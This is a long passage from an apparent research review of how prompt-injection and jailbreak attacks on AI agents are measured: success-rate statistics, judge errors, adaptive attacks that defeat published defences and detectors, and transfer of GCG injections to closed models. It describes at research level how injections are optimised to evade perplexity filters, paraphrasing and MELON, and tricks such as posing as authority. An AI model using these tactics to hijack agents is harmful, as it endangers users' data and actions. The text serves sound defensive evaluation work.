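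Even the interval over pairs is probably too narrow. The 20 pairs in each domain combine 5 user tasks with 4 attacker goals, so one unusually easy goal affects five pairs. Resampling user tasks and goals separately accounts for this. For universal attacks, all 80 pairs also share the same four injections. Resampling the pairs indicates how those injections might do on other tasks, but measuring how much the search varies requires more optimisation runs with new random seeds.

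Once each pair has a couple of dozen trials, adding pairs narrows the interval far more than adding trials to the existing pairs. Under the Beta model, an unlimited number of trials on the same 80 pairs would only narrow the interval from ±2.4 points to ±2.2. Spreading the existing 1,920 trials over 160 pairs, with 12 on each, would narrow it to ±1.8. Using more pairs adds almost no work for a universal attack, but a single-task attack needs a new optimisation for every pair.

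### When no attack succeeds

A measured ASR of zero also has a confidence interval. If an attack succeeds in a share *r* of cases, the chance of seeing no successes in 80 independent cases is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3.7%, so zero successes in 80 cases rules out rates above about 3.7% at 95% confidence. A simpler approximation of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases.

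The denominator should be the number of independent cases. Universal TAP had no successes against GPT-5 on Travel in 480 trials, which would put the upper limit on its success rate at 0.6% if the trials were independent. But the trials cover only 20 pairs, so the data are compatible with universal TAP breaking up to 14% of similar pairs within 24 trials, and more if pairs that share a task tend to break together.

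Small counts above zero are nearly as uncertain. *SecPO* reports 8.8% for its defended model on AgentDojo, which is 7 cases out of 80, with an interval of about 4% to 17%.

These limits cover chance alone, and only for the attacks tried. A better attack could break all 80 cases without contradicting the 3.7%.

### Dividing compute between searching and resampling

Because outputs are random, an attacker can spend compute on repeating a mediocre attack as well as on finding a better one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a budget to divide between the two. Let *T* be the number of optimisation steps and *n*_t the number of outputs sampled from the attack text at step *t*. The attacker picks both to get the most harmful output subject to

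$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(C^{\text{opt}}_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C^{\text{sample}}_{t,k}\right) \le B,$$

where the *C* terms are the compute costs of each step and each sample, and *B* is the total budget. Standard GCG spends nearly everything on optimisation. It samples one output at the very end, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute.

In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step took as much compute as 92 samples of 256 tokens each. Stopping five steps early therefore pays for 460 samples. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on 100 harmful requests and compared the success rates for one sample and for 50:

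| Model | One sample | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after it starts to comply | 6% | 37% |

Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample and less safe with 50. With the same total compute, adding samples raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points across the attacks tested. It made little difference whether the samples were taken at the end of the search or throughout it.

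The number of samples also affects which loss looks best. Beyer and colleagues tried a loss that makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, without specifying any target output. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate was 29% with one sample, against 37% for the usual target, but 84% with 50 samples, against 79%. An evaluator who compared the two only by ASR with one sample would have rejected the loss that works better for an attacker who can sample many times.

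They also checked whether the attack text improved during the search. It improved consistently only for GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, a black-box method from which TAP was developed. Much of the other methods' success may come from the number of outputs they sample during the search. GCG's gains came from making the model refuse less often. When the model did answer, its answers were about as harmful as before.

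These findings all concern jailbreaks of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. A sample from an agent is a complete run with several tool calls, so it takes more compute than generating 256 tokens. But a GCG step in Hofer and colleagues' set-up runs the model on 256 candidates, each in the agent's full input, so skipping one step probably frees enough compute for dozens of agent runs. An evaluator could sensibly stop some searches early and use the compute to test the injections more often. They would then have to report the result as ASR@k, because comparing it with someone else's single-attempt rate would make the attack look stronger than it is.

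### Errors in deciding what succeeded

Every rate so far takes the success check for granted, which is risky when the judge is a language model.

A judge's recall is the share of real successes that it identifies, and its precision is the share of the attacks it labels successful that really are. Hofer and colleagues also found that the judge in TAP's search had a recall of 100% on both target models, although its precision on Qwen3-4B was only 52.3%. Its verdicts on Qwen3-4B were right 53.1% of the time. These figures imply that it labelled about 98% of the attacks on that model successful when about 51% were. A judge that accepts almost every attack will miss few real successes, so the perfect recall doesn't show that this judge is reliable. TAP also keeps the injections that the judge scores highest, which probably selects for those it wrongly accepts.

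Precision can also mislead. The judge's precision on GPT-5 was only 29.4%, even though it was right 85.9% of the time. It wrongly accepted about 15% of the failed attacks on GPT-5, compared with about 97% on Qwen3-4B. Precision was still lower on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-4B because so few attacks on GPT-5 succeeded that false alarms made up most of the claimed successes. For each model, an evaluator should therefore separately measure how often the judge accepts failed attacks and how often it misses successful ones.

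Simple text matching has the same problem. In SEP, a test of instruction-following, each injected instruction comes with a word that should appear in the output only if the model obeys. *SecPO* reports that the official check also counts the word when it appears inside other words, such as "cat" in "indicate". A manual review of 1,024 outputs found that word matching had produced 67 false positives and no false negatives. *SecPO* replaced it with nine votes from three language models and counted a success only if all nine agreed. That rule made no errors on the same outputs.

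Even a small false-positive rate matters when the attacker gets many attempts. Finding no false positives in 1,024 outputs doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3%, and at that rate 800 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 90% of the time. The actual rate must have been much lower, since only about 12% of SEP cases counted as broken for the defended models after up to 800 attempts. In general, though, an evaluator who reports ASR@800 should read the output behind each claimed success, which is at most one output per case if the search stops at the first success.

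*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem in jailbreaking by having people label over 6,000 outputs. Four commonly used judges did little better than chance on average. The outputs were hard to judge because another judge had already classified them all as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. But these hard cases are the ones that matter for ASR@k, where one wrong verdict can make k failed attempts count as a success. The paper singles out Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and so gives the judge thousands of chances to err.

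One proposed correction is to multiply the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision. This works for single attempts if the precision comes from the same model and attack. For ASR@k, the evaluator needs the probability that at least one of a case's claimed successes is real. Beyer and colleagues estimated this probability after people checked 400 outputs that their judge had labeled harmful. The judge was right about 59% of them in the single-sample tests, and about 54% when only one of a request's many samples had been labeled harmful. Their correction lowered GCG's 50-sample rate on Gemma 3 1B only from 73% to 70%, because most of the broken requests had several samples labeled harmful.

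That small correction is plausible if the judge's mistakes on different samples are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request may well misclassify the next. Their single-sample figures are also inconsistent, since multiplying 25% by 59% gives about 15%, but their corrected table has 20%.

### What to report with a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. No one would call a treatment better because more of its patients were alive after two years than another treatment's were after three. A single-attempt ASR and an ASR@800 differ in the same way. For readers to interpret a rate, a report needs to state:

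- what the attacker could write, see and know, and which model version, settings and defences the evaluator tested;
- how many task pairs there were, who chose them and how, and which user tasks and goals they share;
- how many optimisation runs the evaluator made, how many times they tested each injection, and how much compute the search used;
- whether the rate counts trials or pairs, how many attempts each pair got, and whether that number includes attempts made during the search;
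- the number of successes and trials for every pair, so that readers can compute the other rates;
- a confidence interval, and whether it comes from resampling trials, pairs or whole tasks;
- what counted as a success, and how often the check was wrong on hand-labelled outputs from the same model and attack.

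## Judging whether the attack was strong enough

An evaluator with the weights can also run every black-box attack, so a white-box evaluation should never produce a lower success rate than a black-box one. But in Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the white-box attack GCG had a success rate of 24.1%, compared with 45.2% for the black-box attack TAP.

Access to the weights can't have made GCG weaker, so the shortfall must come from the algorithm or from limits the researchers set, such as the 30-token limit. Anyone who measures a low attack success rate has to work out whether the agent is robust or the attack was weak.

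### Why the attack with more access did worse

GCG can only swap single tokens around a fixed sentence, while the language model that writes TAP's injections can switch to a new pretext in one step. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections often posed as orders from someone in authority, and a generic order of this kind often worked on the first attempt. GCG could in principle find a similar short message, but only one token at a time, and a half-written order probably does little to lower the loss.

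Such orders mostly failed against GPT-5. The injections that worked on it disguised the attacker's action as part of the document the agent was reading, or as a step required before it could help the user.

TAP's success also depends on which model writes the injections. Hofer and colleagues ran their TAP experiments with GPT-5 as the writer and again with the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| TAP attack | Writer | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
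|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| Single-task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Single-task | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |

With GPT-5-mini as the writer, universal TAP did less than half as well on Qwen3-4B as universal GCG. A team that used GPT-5-mini would have concluded that gradient-based methods work better for universal attacks.

The writer can also refuse to help. In an early version of the set-up, about 47% of GPT-5-mini's outcomes were empty injections or refusals. Sometimes it wrote injections that warned the agent not to trust them. Changes to its instructions and the scoring reduced the total to about 23%. An evaluator who doesn't read the final injections could mistake these refusals for resistance by the agent.

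TAP wasn't the better attack everywhere, either. Its single-task version succeeded in about 67% of trials in the Slack domain, but in Workspace, universal GCG did as well as TAP or better. Running both and keeping the better one for each task pair gives a higher bound than either alone. If *r*_a(*s*) is the success rate of attack *a* on pair *s*, and there are *n* pairs, then

$$\max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} r_a(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\max_a r_a(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} W(s).$$

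For the two universal attacks on Qwen3-4B, the middle term is between 45.2% and 69.3%. It equals 45.2% if TAP does at least as well as GCG on every pair, and 69.3% if the two attacks succeed on entirely different pairs. The evaluator needs the results for each pair to find out which bound is closer, and should then rerun the chosen injections.

An evaluator with the weights could also combine the methods, for instance by using TAP to write a message and then GCG to improve the tokens around it. That would be a fairer test of what white-box access adds than using GCG alone.

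### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to attack published defences with more than one method. They took twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and chose for each the attacks they thought most likely to break it. Their four families of attack all repeat the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the method that proposes the next ones.

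| Family | How it proposes inputs | Defences attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG's single-token swaps | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model gets five tries per session, in 32 sessions per case, and training makes its more successful writing more likely | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the agent responded, for up to 800 attempts | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Meta SecAlign, Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor, MELON |
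| People | Over 500 competitors write injections by hand for $20,000 in prizes | The same eight as search |

The search sorts past injections into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell. This helps it avoid settling on a single idea too early. A separate model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm and doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

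Attacks on ten of the twelve defences succeeded about 90% of the time or more on at least one model. The exceptions were PIGuard, where attacks succeeded 71% of the time, and Data Sentinel, which was measured differently. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do another task in place of the user's, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues never ran a gradient attack on prompt injection, so their experiments can't be used to rank gradient methods against other attacks there. Hofer and colleagues nonetheless cite the work as evidence that gradient methods are the least effective at prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues used GCG, a gradient method, only against RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, where it succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They do call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend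 working directly on the text.

The figure of 90% also depends on the model behind the defence. These are the success rates on 80 AgentDojo task pairs for two of the four models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
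| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search reached 90% on 14 of the 28 combinations of the four models with an added defence, but on none of those with GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

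The static attack was useless for judging GPT-5 Mini, since it scored 0% with every defence and with none. The search does separate the defences, but imprecisely, because it made one run per task pair and Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs. The gap between 75% and 69% may be due to chance. The fall to 47% with Spotlighting is harder to attribute to chance, and it seems to conflict with their summary that prompting defences add no robustness. On the other three models, Spotlighting made almost no difference.

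PIGuard's lower rates came at a high price. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways researchers use the word "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an injection, sees what happens and revises it. An attack can be either without being the other, so evaluators should report which kind they used.

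Nasr and colleagues' results on MELON show how much an attack gains from search and from knowledge of the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded in 23% of cases. Searching for injections without any knowledge of MELON raised the success rate to 76%, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. After the researchers told the model writing the injections how MELON works, the rate rose to 95%.

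Fitting the attack to the defence also matters for gradient methods. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences with white-box attacks on 100 InjecAgent cases. They used two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B with a prompt to reason before acting, and the other on Llama-3-8B, which its developers had already trained to call tools.

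Zhan and colleagues attacked defences that only change the prompt or the model by running ordinary GCG with the defence in place. For detectors, they optimised the injection both to hijack the agent and to avoid detection. Two defences specifically target the gibberish that GCG produces. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability, so they switched to a version of AutoDAN, which builds its string from left to right and favours readable text. Because paraphrasing rewrites incoming text and breaks up exact sequences of tokens, they optimised an injection that would still work after the rewriting.

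| Defence | Agent | GCG optimised without the defence | Attack fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The fitted attacks succeeded in more than half of cases for every defence and both agents. Without a defence, plain injections succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna-7B and only 9% on Llama-3-8B.

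The study doesn't show which defences are worth using. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much each one interfered with ordinary tasks, and they attacked each defence alone, although a real system might run several together.

They struggled to adapt to agents a different method, also called AutoDAN, which evolves its strings with a genetic algorithm and works well on chatbots. They suspect the long context is the cause. A jailbreak prompt may be a single sentence, while an agent's input also includes tool descriptions and tool outputs, so the attack would need a much longer string to have enough room for useful mutations. If they're right, an attack's success on chatbots is a poor guide to its strength against agents.

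### What happened to Meta SecAlign

Meta SecAlign shows how far apart the answers from weak and strong attacks can be. *SecPO* applied Meta SecAlign's training recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model, and compared it with an undefended copy and with its own method:

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo, static attack | AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | DTap, ready-made attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
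| Undefended | 26.9% | 81.3% | 50.8% |
| Meta SecAlign recipe | 2.2% | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| SecPO | 0.0% | 8.8% | 7.6% |

Measured by the static attack, the Meta SecAlign recipe removes more than 90% of the risk. But Nasr and colleagues' search broke 63 of the 80 task pairs with the recipe and 65 without it. DTap's attacks are also static, but its designers had optimised them in advance, and the attacks came much closer to the adaptive result than AgentDojo's template did.

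*SecPO* gives two reasons for the failure. Meta SecAlign trained only on weak injections made from a template, and its training objective penalises drifting from the original model. The penalty is meant to preserve the model's usefulness, but it applies to inputs that contain injections, which the original model obeys. SecPO instead keeps the model close to how the original would behave without the injection. It also trains on stronger injections, the best of 240 attempts against the model as it learns. The researchers ran that search on Llama-3.1-8B and reused the injections for Qwen3.6-27B.

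The 8.8% deserves more trust than Meta SecAlign's 2.2%, because the same attack, with the same budget, broke 81.3% of pairs on the undefended model, which a weak attack couldn't have done. But the attack is similar to the one used in training. In both, a language model rewrites injections in response to a judge's feedback, so SecPO may have learned to resist what such models tend to write. The AgentDojo figures also come from agents that repeat the user's request after each tool output, which is itself a defence.

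Results on SEP, a test of instruction-following without tools, suggest that the strongest attack can change with the defence. *SecPO* tried three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith, which trains a model to write injections by reinforcement learning, was the strongest against the Meta SecAlign recipe, with a success rate of 95.1%, compared with 89.1% for Nasr and colleagues' search and 84.6% for TAP. Against the SecPO defence, PISmith was the weakest at 7.0%, compared with 12.3% for the search and 12.2% for TAP. Budgets differed between attacks, but each attack had the same budget against both defences. An evaluator who chose PISmith because it was strongest against Meta SecAlign would have underestimated the success rate against SecPO by almost half.

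### A defence that held, against one attack

Progent uses ordinary software outside the model to check each tool call against a set of rules and block any that break them, whatever the model has written. In a small independent test on AgentDojo, with Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent cut the average attack success rate over three runs from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

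That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary injections, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one. This one did worse, so the static attack's 4.2% is the better estimate of the worst case. The testers used a single template for the adaptive attack and a fairly weak agent, and they did not try GCG or any other white-box search.

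There are still good reasons to expect a defence like Progent to hold up better than a detector, because its rules are enforced by software rather than by a model that an injection could mislead. Nasr and colleagues left out related defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside content, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. The equivalent test for Progent is to give the attacker a goal that needs only the tool calls its rules permit. Optimising an injection for a call that the software will block anyway wastes compute and makes the defence look better than it is.

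### Signs of a weak attack

The simplest check is to run the attack on an agent known to be vulnerable. If the attack fails there, its failure on the defended agent is not evidence that the defense works. SecPO's evaluation passes this check.

An evaluator should also plot the success rate against compute. If the curve is still rising at the end of the compute budget, an attacker with more compute would do better. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have stopped finding new attacks while weaknesses remained. Nasr and colleagues' search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 attempts. On 29 scenarios that people also attacked, its success rate reached only 69%. The human competitors together broke all 29, so the search had levelled off with weaknesses still to be found.

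That comparison is between one run of the search and hundreds of people. Of the three competitors who attempted every scenario, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped the search a great deal, so restarting it is a sensible first response to a flat curve.

An easy way to test whether the gradient helps a gradient attack is to replace it with random choices. On Qwen3-4B, GCG with random proposals did at least as well as ordinary GCG. GCG's success rate there was therefore no higher than that of random search with the same number of candidates, and it is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against an attack that made good use of the weights.

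A low loss, or an output that starts with the target text, doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Zhan and colleagues recorded how often the agent's output began with the target as well as how often the attack succeeded. Against a version of Vicuna-7B fine-tuned to resist injections, GCG often produced the target but succeeded less often than it did against other defences. Most of the failures were in cases where the agent had to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. The optimised strings got the agent to fetch the data, but it often didn't send it.

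The average over all the defences shows the same pattern. On Vicuna-7B, the fitted attacks raised success at fetching the data from 48% to 90%. Success at sending it, once fetched, rose only from 64% to 75%, which is below the 81% for plain injections with no defence. More GCG iterations won't help in such a case, and the evaluator needs a target that covers the later step.

AutoDAN had the lowest rate of exact target matches but still succeeded often, because the agent wrote sentences that meant the same as the target in slightly different words. When Zhan and colleagues counted those sentences too, the target rate rose to 62%.

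### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

An attack can also produce many successful injections while searching only a narrow range. He et al. compared PISmith with RL-Hammer, another tool that uses reinforcement learning to write injections, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither tool had used.

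PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. The rates below are for the most successful of the three attacks, on 40 AgentDojo pairs:

| Model and type of training | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe behaviour | 12.5% | 15.0% |
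| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe behaviour | 20.0% | 15.0% |

With 40 pairs, 47.5% against 27.5% is 19 broken pairs against 11. The other three rows differ by only one or two pairs, so the "three of four" result includes only one sizeable difference. The results show that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually leads to a worse one.

He and colleagues suspect that both tools kept reusing a few tricks. Once a tool has found a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, repeating it on the next task earns the same reward as finding a new one. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers had reported that it satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

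To count tricks instead of wordings, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They turned each description into a list of numbers, which form the columns of a matrix *X*, and looked for a small set of basic strategies *D* from which all the descriptions could be rebuilt:

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\,\Gamma\rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert \Gamma\rVert_{1}.$$

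Each column of Γ gives the amount of each strategy in one description. The first term measures how much the rebuilt descriptions differ from the real ones, and the second, weighted by α, penalises using many strategies at once. For a new injection, another language model grades how well the nearest strategies explain it, with grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

If a tool keeps finding new strategies, its collection should explain unfamiliar attacks better as it grows. On one set of unfamiliar attacks, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising, or fell, after the first 50 of its 250 training steps. He et al.'s own tool, which earns a reward for successful injections that its known strategies don't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

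According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers have not checked the grader against human judgment, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence. An evaluator can still use the idea without the matrix by reading 50 randomly chosen successful attacks and sorting them by trick. This would show whether the thousands of attacks claimed use three tricks or thirty.

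The attack on the defence that He and colleagues built with their tool may also have been too weak. Attacks that revised their injections about 250 times per task broke at most 10% of the 40 pairs on each of three models. Help Net Security notes that the team chose those pairs because simple attacks had already broken them on an undefended Qwen3-4B, which makes the test harder for the defence. But Qwen3.5-4B wrote the injections, and it is far smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that attacked SecPO. TAP did much worse when Hofer and colleagues had a weaker model write its attacks, so a stronger model could raise the 10% considerably. He and colleagues say that attacks with a bigger budget may also succeed more often.

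### Do unreadable attacks matter?

Neither evaluation uses gradient attacks in its main test. *SecPO* argues that real attackers don't have the weights, and that a perplexity filter easily catches the gibberish that gradient attacks produce. He et al. add that an agent alternates between writing text and calling tools, and gradients can't pass through a tool call.

The point about tool calls is the weakest of the three because evaluators don't need a gradient through the whole run if they optimise towards a target output. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG inside AgentDojo this way.

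In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter caught 65% of the strings produced by ordinary GCG, but only 1% of those they had optimised to be readable. They had set the filter leniently enough to let through every plain injection in their test set. A stricter filter would have caught more, but it would probably also have blocked legitimate content, since file names, codes and web addresses are improbable text too. A deployer who relies on such a filter should therefore include it in the evaluation and let the attack optimise against it.

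Attackers normally don't have the weights of a closed model, so gradient attacks matter only if injections found on another model also work on the closed one. But the weights of SecPO's defended model are public, so a white-box attacker is a realistic threat to it.

*SecPO* reports two white-box attacks, GCG and Basic Adaptive. On its defended Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded at most 10.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for search. This is somewhat reassuring, but stronger gradient methods now exist, including the AI-written algorithms in *Claudini*.

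Compute time is a poor reason to leave gradient attacks out of an evaluation. According to *SecPO*, the fastest gradient attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. That is too slow for training on 19,000 examples, but it would add less than an hour and a half to an evaluation on 80. Long agent inputs would take longer, perhaps many times longer. Even so, a developer who releases a model's weights and calls it secure has enough compute to run the attack that the release makes possible.

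## Measuring transfer to closed commercial models

Outside evaluators can't run GCG on GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the weights. Instead, they can optimise an injection on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one, as an attacker without the weights would. If such injections usually worked, evaluators could learn a lot about how vulnerable commercial products are from white-box tests of open-weight models.

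Transfer depends heavily on the kind of injection. The random-looking strings that GCG finds on a small model almost never hijack agents built on the leading closed models. Injections in ordinary language transfer much more often, especially those that have already succeeded against a robust model.

### Freezing the injection

The evaluator optimises an injection on one model, the source, then runs other models, the recipients, on the same tasks with the injection unchanged and checks the environment as usual. Rewording the injection after seeing a recipient's response makes the test a black-box attack that starts from the source's injection, which is worth doing but doesn't measure transfer.

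Hofer and colleagues tested GCG injections optimised on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, using 20 task pairs from all four AgentDojo domains. They ran the optimisation four times per pair and tested each injection six times, for a total of 480 trials per model and attack.

| Model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
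| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

The injections still worked fairly often on larger Qwen models but hardly at all on three of the four closed models. The universal injections kept 47% to 76% of their source-model success rate on the larger Qwen models, compared with 35% to 40% for the single-task ones. A universal injection has to work on 18 training tasks, so it probably depends less on the details of any one input and may therefore also depend less on the details of any one model.

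The comparison lacks a control that gives the larger Qwen models the attacker's goal without optimised tokens. Every GCG injection states that goal in plain English, and Qwen3-4B sometimes followed that sentence alone, so some of the 22–36% on the larger Qwen models may not be due to GCG. The optimised tokens probably did help on Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the single-task injections also state the goal in plain English and reached only 1.9%.

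The rates within the Qwen family matter to any company that sells a product built on a close relative of a model it has released. In *Imprompter* (2024), for example, Fu and colleagues used an open-weight model to optimise injections automatically, and attacked a commercial product close to that model.

### The selection effect

Single-task GCG succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 23.0% of trials in the main test and 61.3% in the transfer test. The second rate is higher because Hofer and colleagues tested transfer only with task pairs and injections that had succeeded on the source model at least once. That choice is sensible, because an injection that never worked has little to transfer, but it means that every rate in the table applies only to this selected set.

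Let *q* be the share of injections that worked on the source, *c* the recipient's success rate for those injections, and *d* its success rate for the rest. The rate for all injections is then

$$u = q\,c + (1-q)\,d.$$

If the selected injections are typical of all those that worked, *q* is 23.0/61.3, or about 0.375. For single-task injections on Qwen3-32B, *c* is 24.7%. If injections that failed on the source never work on the recipient, *u* is about 9%. If they work 5% of the time, *u* is about 12%.

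Both *c* and *u* describe realistic attackers. An attacker who tests each injection on their own copy of the source and sends only the ones that work will succeed at rate *c*, but will have nothing to send for pairs where the search failed. One who sends every injection will succeed at rate *u*. The difference hardly matters for GPT-5, because the transferred injections succeeded in under 1% of trials even in the main test, which used all 80 pairs.

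Selection can also make the drop from source to recipient look larger than it is. An injection that truly works 10% of the time has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in six tests, and when it does, its observed rate averages 21%. If the 61.3% comes from the same tests that decided which injections to keep, it is inflated in this way, while the recipients' rates are not. Rerunning the chosen injections on the source before comparing would remove the bias.

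Selection can also bias results in the opposite direction. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) released 95 attacks from a public competition. The attacks had worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model, and Hofer and colleagues cite them as support for their own finding. But the competition's organisers apparently released these attacks because they hadn't transferred. The 95 attacks show that some injections work only on weaker models, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

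### GCG's transfer to chatbots since 2023

The idea that GCG strings transfer comes from jailbreaking. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. Later papers have used GCG as a baseline for their own attacks, with very different results. All the rates below are for jailbreaks in chat, without tools:

| Recipient | Xu and colleagues | Nurlanov and colleagues | Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* |
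|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 53.5% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% | 19.5% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4% (Flash) | 12.5% (Pro) | – |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 0% |

The low rates in the first column don't clearly show a failure to reproduce the 2023 result, because Xu and colleagues optimised one string on a single model, Vicuna-7B, for 500 steps and used it for every request, while GCG's transfer version normally optimises against several models at once. Their test does show that the single-source version achieves little. TAO, a better algorithm also optimised on Vicuna-7B, helped mainly on the oldest target model, reaching 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and 4% to 6% on the two Gemini models.

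GCG accounts for only part of the 31.3% on GPT-4.1. As a control, Lian and colleagues sent the harmful requests with no attack, and GPT-4.1 complied with 16.3% of them, so GCG added about 15 points. GPT-5 complied with none of the requests, with or without the GCG strings.

The zero success rate on GPT-5 reflects both the model and a separate content filter run by Microsoft's Azure service. Lian and colleagues report that the filter often blocked answers the model had already begun to write. A blocked answer is a failed attack for someone deciding whether to use the product, but it hides the result from someone studying whether different models share a weakness. Evaluators should record filter blocks separately from the model's refusals where the interface allows it.

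### Optimising on several models at once

An injection that has to work on several source models can't rely on the quirks of any one of them. GCG is hard to use on several models at once because each model splits text into tokens in its own way. GCG's gradient ranks the tokens in one model's vocabulary, and some of those tokens may not exist in another's.

RAILS avoids the problem because it proposes changes at random. Nurlanov and colleagues turn each candidate into text, let every source model split it with its own tokenizer, and add up the losses:

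$$L_{\text{ens}}(\delta) = \sum_j w_j\,L_j(\delta).$$

The weights *w*_j shift during the search towards the models that the string has not yet broken. These are the transfer rates, again for jailbreaks in chat. The second column gives the average number of search steps that RAILS needed for its first success when it attacked that source alone:

| Source models | Steps to first success | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro 1.5 |
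|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12 | 51.2% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 22 | 70.7% | 9.8% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 173 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
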